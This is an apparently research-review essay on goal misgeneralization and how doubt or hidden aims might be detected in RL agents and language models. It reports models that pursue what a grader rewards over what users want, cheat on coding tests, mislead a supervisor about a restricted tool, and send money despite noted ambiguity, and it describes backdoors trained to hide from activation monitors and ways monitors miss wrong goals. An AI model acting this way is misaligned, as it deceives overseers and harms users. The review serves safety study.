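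In CoinRun, an agent built to keep several goals in play would notice that "get the coin" and "reach the wall" both fit its past rewards, and it would investigate before passing the coin.

The post also explains why such an agent would be cautious. When the odds are known, as with dice, it can sensibly bet on the average outcome. When it doesn't know which model is right, it has to guess, and acting on a wrong model is a little like acting at random. Random changes to a city usually make it worse, so the agent should lean towards the pessimistic estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot similarly plans for the least favourable reward function.

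The argument is persuasive for hypotheses about the world, but it is harder to extend to the goal, because uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about what to pursue play different roles in a decision. Suppose an agent gives a plan 1 point if it ends at the wall and 0 otherwise. The agent studies its designers and becomes 99% sure that they wanted it to get the coin. This discovery may help the agent predict when they will interfere, but it gives the agent no reason to turn back, because a plan that ends at the coin still scores 0.

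A second agent gives a plan 1 point if it achieves whatever the designers wanted. With the same evidence, it scores the coin at 0.99 and the wall at 0.01, so it turns back. The two agents may have identical beliefs and be equally good at learning from evidence. But the second agent's beliefs about what the designers want also guide what it pursues, because its goal is to achieve what they want.

The post restricts its argument to systems like the second agent, which it calls value learners, and predicts disaster for a capable system with a fixed utility function written by people. This concedes most of what is in dispute here, because a proxy goal fixed by training is, for this purpose, much like a utility function fixed by a programmer. Whether training produces a value learner or a system that only behaved like one during training depends on how goals generalize. A system might learn to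 seek people's approval instead of finding out what they want, if both had earned the same reward.

The system may have no separate part where a goal could be uncertain. *Orthogonality is expensive*, another forum post, discusses the assumption that intelligent systems consist of a model of the world, a set of objectives and a planner. Agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy or a value function directly from reward, generally don't separate cleanly into these parts. The coin agent is one such agent, and its preference for the right-hand side is part of the same network that gets it over obstacles. A policy that is optimal for one reward may also do very badly under another.

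Part of the argument still holds. An agent that understands its situation well enough to do science would probably have some representation of what its designers intended, even if it pursued something else. A monitor or a well-chosen question might then uncover that information, which the coin agent may never have had.

### What the extra alarms cost

Every learner described here avoids some failures by asking for help, stopping or taking a longer route, but it will sometimes do these things unnecessarily. Trinh and colleagues left a penalty for asking out of their agent's reward because the burden of asking varies so much between people, systems and uses, so their results don't show how much help is worth asking for.

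The lava example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The robot loses 4 points by taking the detour when the unfamiliar terrain is harmless. If asking Alice lowers its score by 1 point, asking beats an automatic detour when the chance that the terrain is harmless is above 25%. If the terrain is gold worth 20 points, the robot loses 24 points by taking the detour.

Unlike anomaly detectors, learners that compare goals can ignore changes that don't affect what to do, such as repainted walls. Diversified classifiers don't necessarily have this advantage, because their training pushes them to disagree about unlabelled data whether or not the disagreement matters. Some of their alarms will therefore come from disagreements that training created.

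ACE also reduced the help it needed by asking about the goal instead of the next move. The mentor in CoinRun had to help again in each new level, while a single answer about two images was enough to choose the goal for all 50,000 test levels. If designers can present the candidate goals in a form that people understand, even a slow and expensive reviewer may be practical.

A learner that keeps several goals in play has to ask for guidance more often as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each alternative goal differs from the likeliest one in 2% of situations, and the learner asks whenever at least one differs. With one alternative, it asks 2% of the time. With 50 alternatives that differ independently, it asks 64% of the time. Real alternatives would overlap, which lowers the figure, but a learner that keeps every conceivable goal in play will still spend much of its time asking.

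Designers could have the learner ask only when the expected loss from acting is greater than the penalty for asking. If the penalty is 1 point and the learner gives some alternative goal a 1% probability, it would ask only if the mistake could lose more than 100 points. That rule is sensible if the 1% is well founded, but here, as in the corridor, it comes from the learner's initial bias and not from training. Designers could also keep fewer candidate goals, as ACE did with two, and accept the risk that the intended goal isn't among them.

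## Language model agents: does doubt show in what they say and do?

Almost all the clear cases of goal misgeneralization involve agents in games and mazes, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has shown it in a language model. Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, it has been demonstrated only in video games. But in 2022 Shah and colleagues offered two language model examples. In the first, Gopher tended to generate questions about values it already had. In the second, which they labelled only a "possible example", InstructGPT gave advice on robbing a grocery store.

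Part of the dispute is about definitions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour, but that neither they nor Shah and colleagues formally define how little reward counts as low. Without that threshold, it is hard to say whether asking a needless question about the number 6 is the same kind of failure as losing a point at every sphere.

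A commenter on *more examples of goal misgeneralization* objects that the examples are capability failures, and that "goal" is an awkward word for a language model that has merely continued a pattern. The first objection probably fails under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a few worked examples with no missing information might have corrected Gopher. The second is stronger, since a member of the team behind the examples had said earlier in the same discussion that language models in strange situations still look competent in some ways, but are odd enough that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them.

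### Candidates among recent models

A language model counts as an example of goal misgeneralization only if its training rewarded the intended behaviour and it then competently pursued something else. Whether InstructGPT qualifies depends on what its training rewarded. The team suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; if not, the reward itself was wrong, a failure known as specification gaming.

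Several well-known recent results also involve flawed training feedback. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this effect with goal misgeneralization as "unintended misgeneralization". But the training examples were themselves bad, so the model didn't learn a wrong goal from correct feedback.

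*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic experiment that is harder to classify. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Taken alone, the safety training looks like goal misgeneralization, since the good conduct didn't carry over to a setting where the model kept its skills. More varied safety training helped, much as displacing a few coins did in CoinRun. But the misbehaviour itself came from the earlier stage of training, which rewarded cheating.

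The strongest recent candidate comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act on their beliefs about what a grader (whatever scores their answers) rewards. In most training tasks, "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" presumably lead to the same answer, just as going to the coin and going to the wall led to the same moves.

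To separate the two, they fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a Python construction called a list comprehension, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy writes list comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

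Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

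The o3 models kept their skills, and their behaviour fits the goal of satisfying the grader. Whether the reward was correct depends on how often the graders in that run scored answers differently from what users and developers wanted. If they often did, training simply taught the models to follow the grader. Plaut's claim therefore holds if an example must have a demonstrably correct reward and a clear wrong goal that nobody planned, but it looks too strong if suggestive cases count.

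### How training can remove doubt

A model built to misgeneralize can still show what happens to its uncertainty. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate a mixture of two characters. Each multiple-choice question was labelled A or B. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Every response starts with the character's name, and after this stage the model chose each name about half the time.

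The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B. The reward was correct, and the drop can't be a loss of skill because the questions were identical. But the researchers had planted both characters, so the result shows that such a failure is possible without showing that ordinary training produces it.

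The change in the name matters most for a trigger, such as an alarm that fires when the most likely name has a probability below 0.9. This alarm would have fired on nearly every question before the reinforcement learning. Afterwards it would have fired on almost none, even among the questions labelled B, because training had removed both the doubt and the character who could have answered them.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealized learner that mixes fixed policies, which helps explain why a learner might settle on one of two goals that fit equally well. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ, and the whole mixture earns R̄. The learner computes each weight from an adjustable score, and reinforcement learning changes that score at the rate

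wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Suppose two policies with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 both earn 1 point, and another with a weight of 0.1 earns nothing. The mixture's average reward, R̄, is 0.9, so the scores of the two good policies rise at rates of 0.06 and 0.03. The gap between them widens, although both earn the same reward. This effect fades as the worse policies lose weight, because R̄ approaches the reward of the best ones. The Bayesian learner in the corridor, by contrast, kept its original odds between the two goals however long it trained.

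### Confidence in an answer

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. The highest of these probabilities corresponds to a game agent's highest action probability. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) recorded the highest probability for the token that gave the letter of the answer, testing 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

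A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Earlier research had found good calibration in language models with only their initial training on text. The chat models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

Miscalibrated probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.85 separates them. Plaut and colleagues therefore measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, averaged 85.5%, and Falcon 7B, the least accurate, averaged 51.8%. More accurate models generally did better, but there were exceptions. SOLAR 10.7B, for example, answered 67.2% of questions correctly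 but scored only 59.9% on this measure. Chat training appears to distort the information about uncertainty without removing it.

To use this information, a designer needs a threshold for when the model should answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0, a calibrated model should answer when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). If c is 2, the threshold is two-thirds. An overconfident model needs a higher threshold. Plaut and colleagues found that 20 questions with known answers were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved scores.

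These results concern action uncertainty and don't extend to goal uncertainty, because a multiple-choice question specifies the task and leaves only the answer uncertain. A model that has settled on the wrong task can still give its answer a high probability, like the corridor agent that had settled on "go right".

A model could even be more confident when it is wrong. In a variant of the Alice and Bob experiment, the characters answered questions outside their label with the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. On these questions, such a model should choose C with high probability if it knows that the answer is B. If it doesn't know the answer, it spreads its probability over the letters and is sometimes right by luck. An alarm on low confidence would then stop the lucky guesses and let the confident errors through. This prediction is based on how the model behaves, not on a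 measurement of its confidence.

### An agent that may quit

An agent that uses tools can act on doubt by stopping. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether 12 language models would do this. They used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records, so that mistakes harm nobody. Each of its 144 scenarios starts with a harmless request that leaves out something important. The simulation then creates conditions in which a careless guess by the agent is likely to do damage.

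Each model worked with three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. A permissive prompt told the agent that it could stop at any time. A strict prompt told it that it must stop if, for example, every possible action might cause harm, or if it needed more information to act safely. If it could safely gather that information first, it was not to stop. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

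Permission alone made little difference, raising safety by 0.17 on average. The strict prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that designers must explicitly override. Under the strict prompt, the six proprietary models gained an average of 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained only about 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never quit.

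As with other triggers, the results need a comparison with random interruption. An agent that takes no risky action scores 3 for safety, so quitting early raises the score in almost any scenario. If an agent quit immediately in a random share q of scenarios and earned its baseline score B in the others, its average would be

3q + (1 − q)B.

The last column below applies this formula to the proprietary models.

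| Model | Baseline safety | Runs in which it quit, strict prompt | Safety, strict prompt | Safety with random quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 72% | 2.22 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 58% | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 48% | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 28% | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 19% | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 12% | 2.11 | 1.93 |

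Only GPT-5 beat random quitting. The comparison puts the other models at a disadvantage, because a real agent has to look around before it can find a problem, and may take a risk while doing so. Random quitting would probably also reduce helpfulness more. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks but lost only 0.015 points of helpfulness. Either it mostly abandoned tasks that it would have done badly, or the grader gave it credit for explaining what was missing. Every scenario had something missing, so the experiment can't measure false alarms directly.

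An agent can express doubt without changing what it does. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent assumed that the first was the main one and sent the money there. With the permissive prompt, it wrote that the note was ambiguous, reasoned that it had to complete the task to be helpful, and sent the money anyway. With the strict prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

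A monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped the transfer under the permissive prompt, but a monitor of token probabilities might have missed the problem. When a model copies one of two addresses, only the probabilities at the first character where they differ reflect its choice between them. It can assign a probability near 1 to every character after that, so an average over the whole address would hide any doubt about the choice.

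The agent's failure here isn't goal misgeneralization, because the user's request was incomplete and nothing suggests that the agent had learned a wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats handing over to a person when confidence is low as a solution to a different problem from adapting to a changed environment.

Quitting is also a blunt response, and Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping. Researchers would need to test these agents on complete requests as well as incomplete ones, because a model can ask a question without needing the answer, as Gopher's redundant questions show.

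### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a wrong goal even when it contains no doubt. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. An alarm based on expressions of uncertainty would not have gone off. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the request could have caught the problem, because the request states the intended goal independently of the model, as the task description did for the robot monitor Sentinel.

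However, a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action. They therefore measured whether changing the beliefs changed the behaviour, instead of counting how often the model mentioned a grader.

Reasoning can also contain information that the answers don't. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a forum post, describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A prompt urged the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions by writing code to fit particular tests. The researchers removed that prompt and trained the model on only the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training.

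The most likely explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning as well as the code. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% with a stated intention to pass them, and 20% with a remark that one of the tests was wrong. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found no problem. The effect depended on how often a model cheated before training, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini cheated often at first and less after the same training.

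The post distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. It is still relevant to monitoring because it shows that reasoning can reveal a tendency before the tendency affects the answers. That evidence is limited, though, since half of the reasoning didn't mention the tests.

### Missing doubt and undisclosed doubt

An agent that goes ahead without expressing doubt may have none, or it may have some and not disclose it. A better prompt might bring out undisclosed doubt, but not information the model doesn't have.

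The quitting experiment offers some evidence of undisclosed doubt. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of the scenarios when it had permission to quit and 72% of the same scenarios under the strict prompt. It may have recognized the risk in the additional scenarios under both prompts but acted on it only when instructed to. Or it may have quit them because the prompt told it to, without recognizing the risk.

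Testing the agent on a version of each scenario that includes the missing detail could separate these explanations. If the agent quit when the note held two addresses but not when it held one, it must have registered the ambiguity. If it quit equally often with both notes, it was probably just following the prompt. If its actions differed between the two notes but its written reasoning never mentioned the ambiguity, the comparison would also reveal undisclosed doubt. Højmark and colleagues' pairs of models allow a similar comparison, since the two copies differ only in which preference the documents attributed to the grader and which to the opposing authority.

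A model that acts on what its grader rewards, even when the user wants something else, may have no doubt to disclose. It can represent both accurately and be certain which one it will act on. If asked whether it is confident, it would then truthfully answer yes.

A model's answers may not always be truthful. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete the task without the tool. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected honesty much more in a late version from the o3 run than in an early one. A grader can also reward or penalize saying "I'm not sure", so such a model might report doubt only when it expects a reward for doing so.

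Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He therefore proposes asking for help as part of an agent's training, not as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. Catching one would require evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports, perhaps from probes of its internal activations.

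## Language models with a planted aim: can their internals reveal it?

Researchers plant a known, unwanted aim in a language model to test whether its internals can reveal what its own reports might not. Because they chose the aim, they know exactly when the model is doing the wrong thing, and the model can still be confident in its output. This makes it a good test of the reply that a wrong goal must leave some internal trace.

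### The usual reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and the picture is the same in both cases. Christiano suggests taking a set of cases without tampering, explaining why the model predicts a diamond in them, and then checking whether that explanation also covers a new prediction. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, this method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, so it could flag a familiar input and ignore a strange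 one.

A model may have several reasons for the same prediction, and it may be unclear which are bad. ARC therefore assumes only that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases might be the full set of good ones. The detector raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new prediction.

Suppose ε is 1%, so an acceptable set must explain at least 99% of the trusted cases. In those cases, the diamond appears safe 97% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 2.9% because a guard stops a thief, and 0.1% because of tampering that slipped through. A set without tampering still explains 99.9%, so a new case of tampering triggers the alarm. A set without the guard explains only 97.1%, so every acceptable set includes the guard and the detector accepts his success. But if guards had stopped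 thieves in only 0.5% of the trusted cases, an acceptable set could leave them out, and the detector would treat a guard's success like tampering.

ARC accepts that this kind of false alarm is a serious problem for systems meant to find new solutions. A commenter on the forum copy posted by paulfchristiano (2022) thinks wanting to act for unusual reasons is the typical important case. One possible remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A guard who keeps the diamond in place affects both readings, while a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately. The detector could therefore check whether the two readings still have a common cause.

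The scheme also needs a precise definition of what counts as explaining a network's behaviour, which ARC did not have. Practical detectors instead model the statistics of a network's activations on trusted inputs and flag outputs whose activations don't fit. ARC suggested testing these detectors on backdoors, behaviours that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a certain cue.

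### Alice, Bob and the names in the prompt

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. When checking addition, for example, a model given Bob's name was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

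The models still encoded the correct answer when they answered as Bob. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and applied them to hard questions with Bob's name. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. So a network can encode the truth without using it in its answer, and a probe trained without any examples of the untruthful behaviour can recover it.

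For anomaly detection, Mallen and colleagues combined the probe outputs from every layer into one list of numbers per question. They recorded how these numbers varied on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the numbers for each hard question fell outside that pattern. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 by chance. The best detectors averaged 0.95, with results close to 1 on most tasks. Results were lower for questions about capitals, authors and science, where the models had not learned to answer very differently as Bob.

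A detector with an average AUROC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms when used as a trigger, if anomalies are rare. Suppose normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.95, a threshold that flags 1% of normal answers catches half of the anomalous ones. If one answer in a thousand is anomalous, the detector catches 50 anomalies in 100,000 answers and raises 999 false alarms.

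The test also had a shortcut, since every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and a detector could do well by noticing its absence. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that signal correct answers and 16 that signal mistakes. The trusted prompts used four of the first group, and the test prompts used 12 other names from each group. On Mistral 7B, this made detection worse, or at least no better, for every task they compared except modular addition.

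The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures occurred because there was nothing to detect. In the hemisphere task, Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. But it did learn the difference for population and sentiment, and detection was still near chance. The population figures are hard to interpret, because the easy questions all had the answer yes. A standard detector based on activations averaged 0.74 on Llama. Assuming the same bell curves and threshold as before, it would catch about 8% of anomalous answers.

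Using several detectors at once may not help much. Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds, but on Mistral the results of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, apparently because both picked up the same differences. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer gave more independent results, but simply combining them with the activations brought no improvement.

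Bob's rule sometimes gives the same answer as the correct rule by luck. On Mistral, the standard detector scored 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the two rules gave different answers. It therefore works about as well when the answer is right as when it is wrong, which is what Christiano wanted. But it may be detecting the kind of name in the prompt more than the rule the model applies, and these experiments can't fully separate the two.

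### A probe made from a yes and a no

In 2024, Anthropic reported much better detection on its "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a cue appears in the prompt, then defect by insulting the user or writing code with security holes. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations for a yes answer and a no answer, and used the difference as a direction in activation space. Scoring new prompts along that direction predicted defection with an AUROC above 0.99, although the question mentioned neither the cue nor the bad behaviour.

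The method worked across several base models, cues and training methods. Anthropic's explanation is that a simple and very prominent direction in these models represents whether a prompt will make them defect. It left open whether the same would be true of other misaligned models.

Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky models, using common misconceptions and correct statements in place of the question about danger. The probe averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Their models apply faulty rules and don't deceive anyone, so they may have no prominent internal direction that separates good behavior from bad. An agent with a misgeneralized goal seems more like these models than like a sleeper agent. The coin agent has no second mode to switch into, and nothing suggests that it represents running to the wall as a defection.

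### Shaking the weights

Someone who plants a backdoor can also hide it from detectors that read activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) don't use activations. They make many copies of a model, each with small, partly random changes to its weights. They then measure each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples and on a new input, counting the original model's answer to the new input as correct. If the two losses rise and fall together across the copies, the original model's answer to the new input probably relies on the same mechanisms as its answers to the trusted examples.

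Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example. An ordinary input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. An input containing the cue might have losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, giving a correlation of 0. The detector averages an input's correlations over all the trusted examples and raises an alarm if the average is low.

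Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three backdoors. In the first, a fixed tag in the prompt makes the model reply that it hates the user. In the second, the cue is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. For the third, training also penalized any difference between the model's activations on inputs with and without the cue. The table gives the AUROC for each fully trained model.

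| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance on activations | Best detector using activations | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Inferred occupation | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Deliberately hidden | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second row is the most useful for judging the reply. The model's behaviour was almost perfectly reliable, yet the standard activation detector did little better than chance. The altered weights revealed the trace, but the detector was applied in the wrong place.

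The method needs a lot of compute because it requires running many copies of the model and computing gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on cases flagged by an activation detector that needs less compute and has a low threshold. This has the same weakness as the two-stage monitor for drones and self-driving cars, because the better detector never runs on cases the first one does not flag.

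### When the wrong goal is the usual reason

In the tests so far, the planted behaviour has its own cue, and the trusted examples leave that cue out. The model therefore does one thing on trusted inputs and something else when it misbehaves. With a misgeneralized goal, there may be no such difference. The coin agent runs to the right on ordinary levels because it has learned to run to the right, and it runs past a displaced coin for the same reason.

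In ARC's scheme, "right is the way to go" would explain nearly all of the agent's moves to the right in training, so every acceptable set of reasons would have to include it. When the agent ran past the coin, each of those sets would also explain that move, and the detector would not flag it. A perfect definition of "explanation" would not change this, because the explanation would be correct.

Keenan and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. They argue that a stealthy backdoor must mostly use directions in weight space along which small changes hardly affect ordinary performance, since otherwise it would damage that performance and show up in ordinary tests. The backdoor's loss therefore varies independently of the loss on trusted examples. A proxy goal, by contrast, produces the good performance in training, so a weight change that disrupts "run right" should raise the loss both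 on ordinary levels and on levels with a displaced coin. The two losses would then be highly correlated, and the detector would classify the failure as normal behaviour.

Keenan and colleagues say that designers must trust the mechanisms that produce the outputs on trusted examples, as well as the outputs themselves. They found that detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor's cue. For the coin agent, 100% of the trusted set is contaminated, because the agent produces the right output for the wrong reason on every ordinary level.

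The limit doesn't apply to every wrong goal. ARC describes a model whose goal is to produce paperclips and which predicts accurately in training only in order to survive. Once in use, it gives false answers that serve its plan. The same parts of the network may be active throughout, but in training its answers depend on its beliefs about the world, and later they depend on its strategy. ARC hopes a detector could pick up that change. ARC's follow-up, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, addresses the harder question of whether, when a model predicts both good outcomes and ones that only look good, anyone can tell them apart.

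A conflict between goals may also be detectable if a network encodes the intended goal as well as the proxy. The maze agent trained with cheese near the corner had internal signals for the cheese and a tendency to head for the corner, and in training these mostly pointed the same way. Suppose two such signals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The Mahalanobis distance from the average is about 1 when both signals equal 1, but about 14 when one equals 1 and the other −1, although each value is ordinary by itself. A detector could flag the conflict before the agent chose a route.

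This approach wouldn't help if the network had discarded information about the coin or the cheese. In a real network, many values change with each new maze, and those changes could also hide the conflict. A looser correlation could hide it too. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on an agent with a misgeneralized goal.

### Auditing a model for its aim

An audit is an attempt to find out what a model is trying to do, so it can work even when the aim isn't unusual. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases. It also exploited others that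 it had only read about, so it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it. Those three searched the training data, tried prompts designed to draw out the aim, and used sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful features in the model's activations. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the aim.

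This aim resembles a misgeneralized goal more than a backdoor does, because it has no single cue and influences ordinary answers. But the documents described the aim in words, which gave the teams something to search for in the data and probably also gave the network features that people could recognize. The coin agent's designers would have no document stating that the right-hand end matters.

*AuditBench* (2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, and did best with tools that use another model to generate varied prompts. Tools for reading internals sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well alone did not make the agent more successful. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that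 learned it from demonstrations. Misgeneralized goals are more like the behaviours learned from demonstrations, since a policy acquires them from rewarded behaviour.

In emergent misalignment, researchers train a model on a narrow behaviour and it unexpectedly misbehaves more broadly, as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after this kind of training. Several features had become more active, including one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour. Its activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned.

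This is good evidence that a broad change in behavior can have a simple internal trace that nobody planted directly. But the method requires an earlier, well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Designers of language models often have one, because fine-tuning starts from an existing model. The coin agent learned to run right while it learned to play, so no earlier version both played well and pursued the coin. People can also easily recognize the toxic persona as bad, whereas a feature for "the wall is ahead" would look harmless.

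### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can read a goal from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, which stood in for two goals. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but neither kind did better than chance.

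Rajcic and Søgaard explain this by multiple realizability, the idea that very different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. For example, in a network with a layer of ten hidden units, rearranging the units together with their connections gives about 3.6 million sets of weights that compute the same function. A classifier trained on raw weights has to learn that all these sets are equivalent.

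Researchers train each probe for quirky models or sleeper agents on the activations of a single network, whereas the experiment assumes that one classifier should be able to read a goal from the raw weights of any network. Within a single network, each unit keeps its place, and known inputs show what it responds to. The probe therefore doesn't have to handle the many ways units could be arranged in other networks, although it may need retraining for each new one.

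Even for weights, the result may be better evidence about the form of the data than about goals. Multiplying the layers of a linear network together gives a single set of numbers that describes everything the network does. If the two tasks required different class boundaries, a classifier given those numbers could probably have told the tasks apart easily. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the bias of their classifiers may have contributed to the failure.

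Two of their conceptual arguments do extend to activations. First, a mouse may seek something yellow without representing cheese. Cheese is then its goal partly because of a fact about the maze, that only the cheese there is yellow. Second, a probe can't easily distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. A readout of "go right" from the coin agent would be accurate, but someone would still need to know where the coin was to see that the goal was wrong.

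### An impossibility result and what it assumes

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument that training can't determine which goal a system learns. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation. Their Lemma 1 considers a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that differs substantially outside the training situations, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations.

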